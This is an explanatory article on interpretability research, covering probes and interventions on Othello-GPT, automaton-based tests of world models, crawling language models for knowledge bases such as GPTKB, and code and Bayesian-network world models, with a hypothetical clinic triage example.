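A high probe score shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the language model may not use it. A probe might read a patient's age from the clinic's messages even if age never affects the answer. Researchers therefore intervene by altering the hidden state until the probe's reading changes.

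### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips any line of enemy discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. To list the legal moves, a player therefore has to know the current colour of every disc, and a disc may change colour several times during a game.

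In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02 per cent when they removed from the training data every game with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

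They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than their error rate of about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in a form that no linear probe could decode.

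They intervened by adjusting the hidden states in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, and counted both missing and illegal moves as errors. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. The second result is more impressive because no such position appeared in training.

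*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the conclusion about linear formulas was wrong because the earlier probes had used the wrong categories.

| Probe | Categories | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

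"Mine" means the colour of the player about to move, so black discs are "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns. A readout in terms of black and white therefore has to reverse its answer every turn, which a linear formula cannot do. The new categories also simplified the intervention. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the hidden states changed a disc's owner and left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier method.

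A 99.6 per cent score could still overstate what the network computes, if the list of moves gives most of the board away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this with a "floor", the best score from a simple description of the input. For Othello, the description recorded who placed each disc but ignored all flips. Garg then rescaled each probe's score:

share recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

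The ceiling is 100 per cent, because the moves determine the board. The floor is the accuracy of a method that never flips a disc. With squares labelled black, white or empty, the floor was 80 per cent, and the old linear probe scored below it. With squares labelled mine, yours or empty, the floor was 81 per cent, and the linear probe closed more than nine tenths of the gap between floor and ceiling, so the hidden states do reflect the flips.

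However, the board explains only part of what the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the board, the reverse of the order Nanda and colleagues expected. When few squares are empty, a shortcut such as checking whether an empty square has enemy neighbours may often be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so at least two mechanisms seem to operate together.

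### Places and dates

Unlike Othello-GPT, which models only one game, Llama 2 is a family of general-purpose language models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of place names through the Llama 2 models, took the hidden state at the last token of each name and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. The table compares R² for the largest model (70 billion parameters) with a baseline that Garg computed from the spelling of the names alone. Spelling helps predict location because, for example, a place whose name ends in "-grad" is probably in eastern Europe.

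| Places | Probe | Floor from spelling |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.33 |

Gurnee and Tegmark took the New York figure as a hint that large models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. The figure no longer supports that idea, because the probe's score is within the margin of error of Garg's floor, and many of the names contain a borough or a number. The results for the world and the United States are well above the floor.

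Even there, the map might be in the probe rather than the language model. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model could represent only which country a place is in, while the probe learns the countries' coordinates from its training data. They tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where chance is 0.5. The probes usually placed the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

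The same method recovered dates, such as the years in which historical figures died, with an R² of 0.835. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and Tegmark also set a single neuron to various values, which changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. However, this experiment does not show that the model uses a map when it answers questions about places.

A map is also a limited kind of world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a scale proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, which runs from a look-up table to a map, then to an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets in motion), and finally to a simulator that can be used to answer "what if" questions. Coordinates in hidden states are at the level of the map. To go beyond a map, researchers have to study how a state changes. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies this in Othello-GPT,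 using probes and sparse autoencoders to detect violations of the rules.

### States without looking inside

Behaviour alone can also show whether a model tracks a state. Suppose a lamp is off at first, "press" toggles it and "wait" does nothing. The histories "press, press" and "wait" both leave the lamp off, so a model that tracks its state must predict the same results for any further actions after either history. "Press" and "wait" leave the lamp in different states, so the model's predictions after them must differ for at least one sequence of further actions.

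The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, turns this idea into a definition of a state. Let L be the set of histories that get the answer "yes", which for the lamp are the ones that leave it on. As *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) states the condition, two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w,

uw is in L exactly when vw is in L

Each group of equivalent histories is one state. If there are finitely many groups, a finite automaton describes L exactly. An automaton is a diagram of states in which an arrow for each possible token leads to the next state.

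In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) derived two tests from the theorem. In their version, L is the set of legal sequences, and the model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above 1 per cent.

The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both, so a pair scores 1 if no continuation separates them and 0 otherwise. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second:

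recall = (true separating continuations that the model accepts only after the first history) ÷ (all true separating continuations)

precision = (separating continuations in the model's behaviour that are truly separating) ÷ (all separating continuations in the model's behaviour)

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show why checking only the next move is not enough. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that ignores the board and chooses columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions. Its recall is zero because it never treats a full column differently from an empty one.

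### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions between the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the streets. They also tested how the models handled detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

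| | Shortest routes | Altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn legal (rounded) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe identifies the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

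The first two models do very well on tests of legal turns and on probes, but they fail when a few turns are changed. Probes can recover the current intersection from the models' hidden states, yet the models do not treat two routes to the same intersection as interchangeable.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their procedure added a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn with real ones. The resulting map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the rate the model made them, the map came out much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

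However, the incoherent map came from the model that handled detours best. A model can evidently violate Manhattan's geography in many places and still reach its destination almost every time, so the map is a poor guide to how often the model will fail in practice. The compression score is also strict, because a pair scores zero if even one continuation falls on the wrong side of the 1 per cent threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids this threshold by testing models with adversarial sequences, which are chosen to make them fail.

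General-purpose models showed a similar pattern on small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about what could follow each set.

The clinic could apply the idea of compression without access to the weights. Two messages that give the same facts in a different order describe the same patient, so adding the same detail to both should change the answer in the same way. The full test isn't possible because it requires the true automaton, which nobody has for chest pain.

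### Orbits and the force law

A model trained on the movements of planets might learn to predict their orbits without learning what causes them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tests for this by giving a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and examining how it generalises. If the model has learned Newtonian mechanics, its generalisations should depend on masses, distances and velocities.

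They trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. The predicted forces were poor. A symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not even contain the distance. For a reference model that received the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

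The experiment shows that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law or any other single simple formula that the search could find. The strange formulas should not be taken as the network's own laws, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, and when no simple law fits the predictions, that formula may be close to arbitrary.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. After training, a linear readout of position from the token embeddings reached an R² of only 0.86, and a network needs accurate positions to compute distances. Liu and colleagues trained new, simpler models on the plain coordinates, added some noise to make them robust,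 and varied how many earlier positions each model could use.

| Positions the model can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network sees a long stretch of the orbit, it appears to fit an ellipse to the whole path and extend it, much as Kepler did before Newton. This version also predicted the orbits more accurately. So a network that fails a test for one correct world model may have learned a different correct one, such as these ellipses, which an analyst looking only for forces would miss.

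This evidence comes from probes, without interventions. Restricting the network to two positions also builds in much of Newton's law. Over a short time step, the next position is twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. A network that receives only two positions can hardly predict well without computing something close to that term.

### Extracting an automaton by queries

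The tests so far check a model against an automaton that the analyst already has. The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, instead builds one from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given sequence is accepted. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample.

Suppose an analyst questions a language model about the lamp:

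1. With no actions, the model answers "off". After "wait" it answers "off", and after "press" it answers "on". "Press" has led to a different answer, so it becomes a second state.
2. After "press, press" the model answers "off", and after "press, wait" it answers "on". Each matches a state already found.
3. The analyst can now draw an automaton with two states. "Press" moves between them and "wait" changes nothing.
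4. The analyst looks for a counterexample.

Nobody can compare an automaton with a language model on every sequence, so in the last step the analyst tests a sample. Suppose this model follows a crude rule and answers "on" whenever it sees three or more presses. The two-state automaton agrees with the model on every test with up to three presses, but at four presses the automaton gives "off" and the model answers "on". L* then splits the states until there are four, for zero, one, two, and three or more presses.

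The two-state automaton describes the lamp correctly, but only the four-state automaton reproduces the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The model's mistake is also a compression error, because zero presses and two presses leave the lamp in the same state, yet the model gives different answers after two more presses.

Researchers first applied this approach to recurrent networks, an older design that carries a single running state from token to token. Transformers, the current design for language models, have no such state because they attend to the whole history at every step. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) extends the method to transformers by using the space of their internal representations in place of the running state. Recurrent networks remain a convenient starting point, and *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) builds its automata from them.

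Transformers can also store the state in their own output. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studied versions of GPT-2 that write out intermediate steps while combining a series of operations, such as rearrangements of five objects. Each problem has 60 possible states. Neurons in a late feed-forward layer of the small model could be sorted by the transition they handle, and the models treated different histories alike when they led to the same state. The automaton was still present when model size increased from 124 million to 744 million parameters.

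These are small, closed tasks, and L* becomes slow beyond them because its running time grows with the number of states. The Manhattan automaton needs a state for every pair of current intersection and destination, or about 21 million states for 4,580 intersections. Sampling pairs of histories is therefore far more practical than extracting the whole automaton.

### Coherent models or rules of thumb

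Some researchers take this evidence to show that language models contain coherent world models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a persuasive example. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and finding strongly similar features across models. The best evidence for this view is still the intervention on impossible boards, in which the network's moves followed a position that could not have appeared in its training data.

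Others think the networks rely on many local rules of thumb. For example, one neuron in Othello-GPT responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it. It also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to search for such neurons. It is less clear how many rules belong to single neurons, and *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* found mild evidence against the idea that they do.

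The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns what the network represents and the other how it computes that representation. Hundreds of local rules can produce a board that is right on 99.6 per cent of squares. Later layers can then use that board, which is why editing it changes the network's output. The disagreement matters in unusual board positions, where a general procedure would still give the right board but a collection of rules might not.

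The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues suggests another possibility, that a network tracks only as much of the state as it needs to predict the next token. When they trained models to write out the Othello board, the boards were often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Such a model would pass any test of legal moves even though it couldn't count the discs correctly.

Training data also makes a large difference. Othello-GPT did well on the compression and distinction tests when trained on random games, but badly when trained on championship games. The taxi models likewise did better when trained on random walks than on shortest routes. Text written by people is more like championship games, because people write with a purpose and leave most possible sentences unwritten. Othello-GPT's success with random games may therefore be a favourable case, and is weak evidence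 that a chatbot would have equally coherent models of medicine or law.

If a language model contains a coherent world model of some subject, an analyst can aim for a compact description, with one set of states and one rule for how they change, and expect it to hold across many tasks. If it contains rules of thumb instead, a faithful description will be a long list that gives the range of cases each rule covers, and each rule will need a separate test. A tidy map would then describe the world better than it describes the language model. At the clinic, a probe for "possible heart attack" might be right on nearly every message, but if the signal comes from separate rules about age, sweating and common phrases, all of them could fail when a patient describes the pain in an unusual way.

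## Writing a model's knowledge out as rules, graphs and programs

A language model can also write the description itself, as a set of rules, a collection of facts or a program. People can read the result, and a computer can run it. If the clinic puts a printed guideline on chest pain in the prompt and asks for rules, the rules describe the guideline. Without a document in the prompt, they describe what the language model can recall from training. In both cases, the rules may not match how the program that sorts messages chooses between "urgent" and "wait".

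### Turning a textbook into Prolog

Longar and colleagues converted supplied text. They took one chapter from each of two textbooks, on deep learning and on language processing, and worked as follows:

1. Divide the chapter at its natural breaks into parts of up to ten pages.
2. For each part, ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to act as a teacher planning a lesson and to write a Prolog program using a fixed list of predicates.
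3. Ask GPT-4o to merge the programs into one and connect the concepts across parts.

A predicate is a statement with blanks, and theirs were isConcept(A), isSection(S) and isPrerequisiteOf(A, B). The following made-up program uses two of them.

```
isConcept(vectors).
isPrerequisiteOf(vectors, matrices).
isPrerequisiteOf(matrices, matrix_multiplication).
isPrerequisiteOf(derivatives, gradient_descent).
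needs(X, Y) :- isPrerequisiteOf(Y, X).
needs(X, Z) :- isPrerequisiteOf(Y, X), needs(Y, Z).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and words that begin with a capital are blanks to fill in. The last line therefore means that X needs Z if Y is a prerequisite of X and Y needs Z. A student can ask what to learn before matrix multiplication:

```
?- needs(matrix_multiplication, What).
What = matrices ;
What = vectors.
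```

No line of the program links vectors to matrix multiplication. Prolog derived the second answer by chaining two facts.

Longar and colleagues compared the results with the chapters by hand. In the deep learning chapter, GPT-4o correctly identified linear algebra, calculus and probability as separate branches. But it left vectors and matrices out of linear algebra and placed matrix multiplication apart from its basics. In the denser chapter on language processing, it captured regular expressions well but lost the order in which the book teaches them. It reduced the other topics to their most prominent concepts.

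A Prolog interpreter can find syntax errors, and Longar and colleagues occasionally had to correct the format of names. It can also find some contradictions. For example, the query needs(X, X) should return nothing, because no concept can be its own prerequisite. It can't detect omissions, because Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false. If the two lines about matrices were missing, it would answer "false" when asked whether matrix multiplication needs vectors. A student would have to read the chapter to find out whether the textbook denied the connection or GPT-4o had skipped it.

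The review also suggests that some of the content came from outside the text. The merged program included gradient descent and backpropagation, which the chapter mentions only briefly. GPT-4o may have given them more weight because they are central to deep learning. One could test this by changing a few prerequisites in the chapter and checking whether the program changes to match.

### Crawling a model for facts

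An analyst who wants to find out what a language model has stored has to leave the source text out of the prompt. In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) started from a single name, such as Alan Turing, and expanded outwards to build a knowledge graph. The graph is a collection of subject, relation and object triples, such as (Alan Turing, educated at, King's College).

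The procedure first prompts GPT-3 for the subject's other names and the relations that apply to it. It then prompts for the objects of each relation, such as the schools Turing attended. It words each relation in several ways and keeps an object only if at least two wordings produce it. The objects it keeps then become new subjects.

GPT-3 usually invented an answer when it lacked one, so Cohen and colleagues showed it ten example questions, five of them answered "Don't know". They took those five from questions that GPT-3 had previously got wrong. For 100 test subjects, the full procedure raised the share of correct facts from 54.6 to 83.3 per cent in graphs that went one step from the subject, and from 43.4 to 82.0 per cent in graphs that went two steps. They stopped at two steps, partly because a wrong object leads to questions about the wrong thing, and so to more errors.

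They call anything the model states a belief, and they call a belief knowledge if it is true. Their filters make the graph more accurate by removing false beliefs. This helps someone who wants a reference work, but it also removes some of the errors an auditor is looking for. For example, if a clinic's language model stated that heart attacks do not occur before age 40, an auditor would want that triple in the graph.

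### GPTKB

*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) made crawling efficient enough to cover millions of subjects. Instead of asking separate questions about relations, it used one prompt to request all of a subject's triples. It requested more triples for famous subjects. The language model then identifies which objects are names, because early crawls without this step drifted into translations and stock phrases. Each new name becomes the subject of another prompt.

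The crawl started from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined an early form of hypertext, and followed names for ten steps. It took 27 hours, and GPT-4o-mini returned triples for 2.9 million of the 5.8 million names tried. Relations with similar names, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", were then merged to produce a database called GPTKB. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the crawl with the larger GPT-4.1, and *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined the result.

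| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million |
| Subjects | 2.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,000 |
| Judged true | 31% | 75% |
| Judged plausible | 61% | 5.5% |
| Judged false or implausible | 8% | 19.5% |
| Marriages recorded in both directions | 2.5% | 16% |

The accuracy figures come from samples of triples. For each one, a program searched the web for the subject and object, and another language model judged whether the top five results supported the triple. The larger model probably does have more knowledge. When Hu and colleagues tested about 20,000 subjects per model, web searches confirmed 38 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's triples and 78 per cent of those from the larger GPT-4o. But the share judged false also more than doubled between the two databases, while the share judged "plausible" fell almost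 to zero. A better model should not produce a larger share of false triples, so the judge may have applied the labels differently in the two studies.

Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75 per cent with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2 per cent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The gap shows that a high test score is a poor guide to the accuracy of facts the model generates itself. It doesn't mean that the test overstates what GPT-4.1 knows by 15 points, because choosing among options is easier than generating a fact. Accuracy in the database varied by subject area, from 67.5 per cent for sports to 75.7 per cent for locations.

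A computer can check a graph of this size for inconsistencies without having the correct answers. GPTKB has five entries for the River Elbe under slightly different names. Three give its length as 1,094 km and two give it as 1,091 km, so either at least two entries are wrong or the sources measure the river differently. The database also contains "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", characters that GPT-4o-mini apparently made up by continuing a number series.

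Some errors in the database come from the extraction process rather than from GPT-4.1. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples from v1.5 that they could not confirm by hand. In 32 the object was wrong, and in nine the subject was obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. In the other nine the relation made no sense, probably because the merging step had combined relations that do not belong together. For example, one triple listed a television series' catalogue number as its "method".

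### What a crawl leaves out

*Epistemic Twins*, a 2026 paper from the same group, proposes large readable copies of a model's factual knowledge as a third way to study it, alongside tests and internal tracing. It argues for crawling on the ground that the other two methods find only what the experimenter thought to look for. A crawl can turn up unexpected material, such as GPTKB's 24,000 triples about people's hobbies, a relation that the public database Wikidata does not record.

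However, a crawl records what the model mentions, which may be a skewed sample of what it knows. When asked whether it knew of more men or more women, ChatGPT answered more men. Ghosh and colleagues mark this as false because the v1.5 database labels 1.16 people as female for every one it labels as male, but the database gives a gender for only about 22 per cent of people. In the earlier GPTKB, nearly twice as many people were labelled "female" as "male", yet male first names were more common than female ones (47 per cent against 37 per cent). The most likely explanation is that the model mentions gender more often for women, in which case ChatGPT may have been right.

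The result also varies from run to run. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 of the runs it gave about 21 triples, and in 32 it gave about 38. A single run therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can output.

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested the repeatability of whole crawls restricted to one topic. They ran ten crawls of GPT-4.1-mini on ancient Babylon with the same settings, and each ended after about three hours with roughly 1,670 names. On average, two crawls shared a third of their combined names, so about half the names in each were missing from the other. Some names differed only in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", but counting names with near-identical meanings as matches raised the shared portion only to 58 per cent. Well-known names recurred more often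 than obscure ones.

Some crawls never finished. Giordano and Razniewski stopped Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, after 96 hours, when it had produced 440,000 names for ancient Babylon. Many were invented or off topic, such as Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. The size of a crawl is a bad measure of knowledge because a model that invents more names will produce a larger graph.

A newer project, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), crawls models for whole encyclopedia articles instead of triples. The project generated about 1.3 million articles from three models and checked 20,092 individual claims. On a random sample of subjects, external sources supported 68.4 per cent of GPT-5-mini's claims, refuted 1.2 per cent and could not settle the remaining 30.5 per cent. The supported share fell from 94 per cent one link from the starting article to 56 per cent six links away, while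 the refuted share never exceeded 2 per cent.

Saeed and Razniewski read this as a sign that the evidence runs out before the model's knowledge does. For one article, a wider search confirmed five of the six claims that Wikipedia could not settle. But claims about an invented person would also go unrefuted, so the low refutation rate is weak evidence of accuracy on obscure subjects, where invention is most likely. Saeed and Razniewski accept that the evidence cannot separate rare knowledge from plausible fabrication.

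### Judgements on named axes

Triples suit facts that are either true or false, but much of what a language model has learned is a matter of degree, such as how energetic jazz is compared with techno. *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method* (Rothenfusser and Blando, 2025) records such judgements as positions in a space with named axes. For apples, the axes might be sweetness, juiciness and crispness, with Granny Smith at (0.2, 0.5, 0.8).

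Rothenfusser and Blando used music as their test case. The streaming service Spotify rates every song on eight scales, including danceability, energy and tempo. The researchers collected the ratings of about 15 million songs and cut each scale into six ranges with equal numbers of songs, which gives 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) cells. They described the scales to GPT-4o-mini and had it choose a cell for each of 50 genres. They worded each request in 47 ways, such as "Play me jazz songs" and "I'm in the mood for jazz music".

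They measured the distance between two positions a and b in the usual way:

distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₈ − b₈)²)

For a typical genre, the 47 answers lay 0.156 from their average position, compared with 0.765 for random positions, so the wording of the request made little difference. But consistency alone is weak evidence of knowledge, because a program that gave the same cell for every genre would be perfectly consistent.

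GPT-4o-mini's average position for a genre was 0.46 from the centre of that genre's real songs in the Spotify data. Pairing genres at random gave a distance of 0.66, so the model's placement was about 30 per cent closer than chance. Rothenfusser and Blando call this strong alignment, which overstates the result. The error is three times as large as the variation between wordings, so the model's answers were consistent but often inaccurate. The model did better on each genre's direction from the middle of the space, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 against 0.64 for random pairs.

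Some of the error may come from the data. Spotify attaches genres to artists, not songs, so a jazz singer's Christmas record counts as jazz. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for the position of music the model would *recommend*, and a good recommendation for someone in the mood for jazz need not be at the centre of the genre.

With named axes, a computer can check that every position is valid and measure how much it changes when the prompt is reworded. It can also compare the positions with data if somebody has already scored the same things on the same scales, which is rare outside music. Because the analyst chooses the axes, consistent answers do not show that the model itself organises music by danceability or tempo. Rothenfusser and Blando acknowledge that asking for positions is a very indirect way to find out what the model represents internally.

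### Rules that predict what happens next

Programs allow a stronger check, because their predictions can be compared with what happens. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a language model writing the code once, after which the code makes the predictions. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model at Google DeepMind receives the rules of a game and records of a few games played at random. It writes a Python program that lists the legal moves and works out the result of each. Every recorded move becomes a test, and the language model revises the program until it passes all the tests or the budget runs out. A planner then uses the program to look ahead. Together, the planner and program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, in nine of ten games.

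Most situations outside games also involve chance. If a pizzeria buys a better oven, the price and the shorter cooking time can be calculated, but the effect on customers is uncertain. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the world model in two, using code for the certain part and a Bayesian network for the uncertain part. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities whose probabilities depend on it, without forming a loop.

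For the code, GPT-4.1-mini reads a description of the business and writes many short functions. Some calculate the effect of an action, some update the state each day, and some check whether an action is allowed. CASSANDRA runs this code on recorded events and looks for four types of error:

- The code crashes.
- It forbids an action that was in fact possible.
- It allows an action that was in fact impossible.
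- It predicts the wrong values.

For each error, the language model proposes several repairs that add, remove or replace one function. CASSANDRA keeps the best repair only if it also improves predictions for a separate set of events, which guards against repairs that fit only a single case.

For the network, the language model first puts the quantities in a causal order and suggests arrows. A search then changes arrows at random to find the diagram E with the highest score:

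score(E) = average log-probability of the data − λ₁ · (arrows ÷ quantities²) + λ₂ · log P("yes")

P("yes") is the probability that the language model answers "yes" when asked whether the diagram fits the description. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how much simplicity and the language model's answer count.

This example uses invented numbers, with eight quantities, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. Diagram A has five arrows, an average log-probability of −2.00 and a P("yes") of 0.9. Its score is −2.00 − 0.078 − 0.011 = −2.089. Diagram B has eight arrows and fits the data slightly better, at −1.95, but its P("yes") is only 0.3. Its score is −1.95 − 0.125 − 0.120 = −2.195, so the search ranks A higher.

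Lymperopoulos and colleagues tested the networks in a simulated coffee shop, where a planner set prices and managed stock for 50 days. The planner used the simulator's own rules for effects that were certain, so only the networks differed.

| Network | Average error in predicted money | Money after 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 128.8 | 9,951 |
| Every quantity predicted separately | 126.1 | 4,853 |
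| Search from a random diagram, without the language model's opinion | 127.3 | 1,670 |
| Quantities linked in a random chain | 133.2 | 988 |

The four networks predicted money about equally well, but the planner earned ten times as much with the best network as with the worst. In the simulator, satisfied customers attract more customers on the same day. The full method found this link even though the description did not state it. Because one day resembles the next, a planner without the link can predict an ordinary day well but still misjudge the effects of its own changes.

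The learned diagram also contains an arrow between the coffee stock and the milk stock that does not exist in the simulator. The arrow fits the data and sounds reasonable, so neither the data nor the language model's evaluation removed it. People can read the diagram's arrows, but not the small neural network that calculates the probabilities at each quantity.

In a harder simulation of a theme park, the planner avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in about 95 per cent of 36 runs with the complete system, and in 29 per cent when it predicted every uncertain quantity separately. Correcting the code against recorded events raised its accuracy in predicting whether an action was allowed from 85.9 to 94.5 per cent. Each correction also moves the code closer to the simulator and further from GPT-4.1-mini's initial interpretation of the description, so the first draft is the better record of that interpretation,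 including its mistakes.

### Rules that the tests miss

A program can pass every test and still be wrong about something important if the tests don't cover it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrated this using a small board game with an extra tiebreak rule. The rule decides 2.5 per cent of randomly played games but about half of the games between competent players. When the instructions omitted the rule, a language model could write a program that passed all the tests on random games. A planner using a program without the rule won 40.4 per cent of its games against a planner using the true rules, where an even match would give 49.5 per cent.

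If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, and the tests cover N games, then

chance that the tests miss the rule = (1 − r)ᴺ

This is about 8 per cent for r = 0.025 and 100 games, and about 90 per cent for a rule that matters in one game in 1,000. The clinic would face the same problem if it tested extracted rules on ordinary messages, because the presentations that matter most, such as a heart attack without chest pain, may rarely appear in the sample.

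Choosing better tests helps more than adding more of them. In a different game, which Aguilar Martín designed to hide a fault, 2,000 random playthroughs did not reveal the fault, but replacing one of them with a competent player's playthrough did. In the tiebreak case, giving the language model more examples did not help. The model encoded rules that the instructions stated but never worked out the missing rule from examples. If this holds generally, a program written this way mostly reflects its instructions and is most likely to lack the rules they leave out.

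### Whether other answers depend on the rules

None of these checks shows whether the language model uses the extracted rules when it answers other questions. Aguilar Martín had a language model write Connect Four as a program. A planner using that program won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing its own moves. The planner's ability to look ahead explains much of the difference. Even so, reading the program would teach someone the rules of Connect Four but almost nothing about how the language model picks a move.

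Marriage gives a more direct example. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, and any language model as good as GPT-4.1 can state this rule. Yet only 16 per cent of marriages in GPTKB v1.5 appear in both directions. The crawl might have left out the queries for the others, so Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing direction of 100 marriages. It named the right spouse in 9 per cent of cases, gave no answer in 13 per cent and gave a wrong answer in the rest. The model evidently does not apply the rule to the marriages it has stored. Many of these cases probably involve a famous person and a little-known spouse, and the model can recall the marriage from the famous person's name but not from the spouse's.

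One line of Prolog could add the missing reverse triple for every marriage in the graph. The graph would then be more complete, and each added triple would be correct wherever the original was. But the graph would describe GPT-4.1 less accurately, because it would contain many answers that the model does not give when asked.

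## Testing whether an extracted model matches the original

The marriages in GPTKB show that a true, readable rule can still predict a language model's answers badly. Researchers can compare an explanation with a language model on the cases used to build it, on new cases, after changes inside the network, and step by step. These tests get stricter in that order, but a wrong explanation of the language model can pass any of them, and none of them checks whether the explanation is true of the world.

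Suppose the engineer's under-40 rule is wrong about the clinic's language model, which actually reacts to the casual writing style of many younger patients.

### The cases used to build the explanation

When the output is a number, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

If the language model gives four messages probabilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of being "urgent", and the surrogate predicts 30, 30, 70 and 70, the squared errors add up to 400. The squared distances of the language model's probabilities from their average of 50 add up to 2,000, so R² is 1 − 400/2,000 = 0.8.

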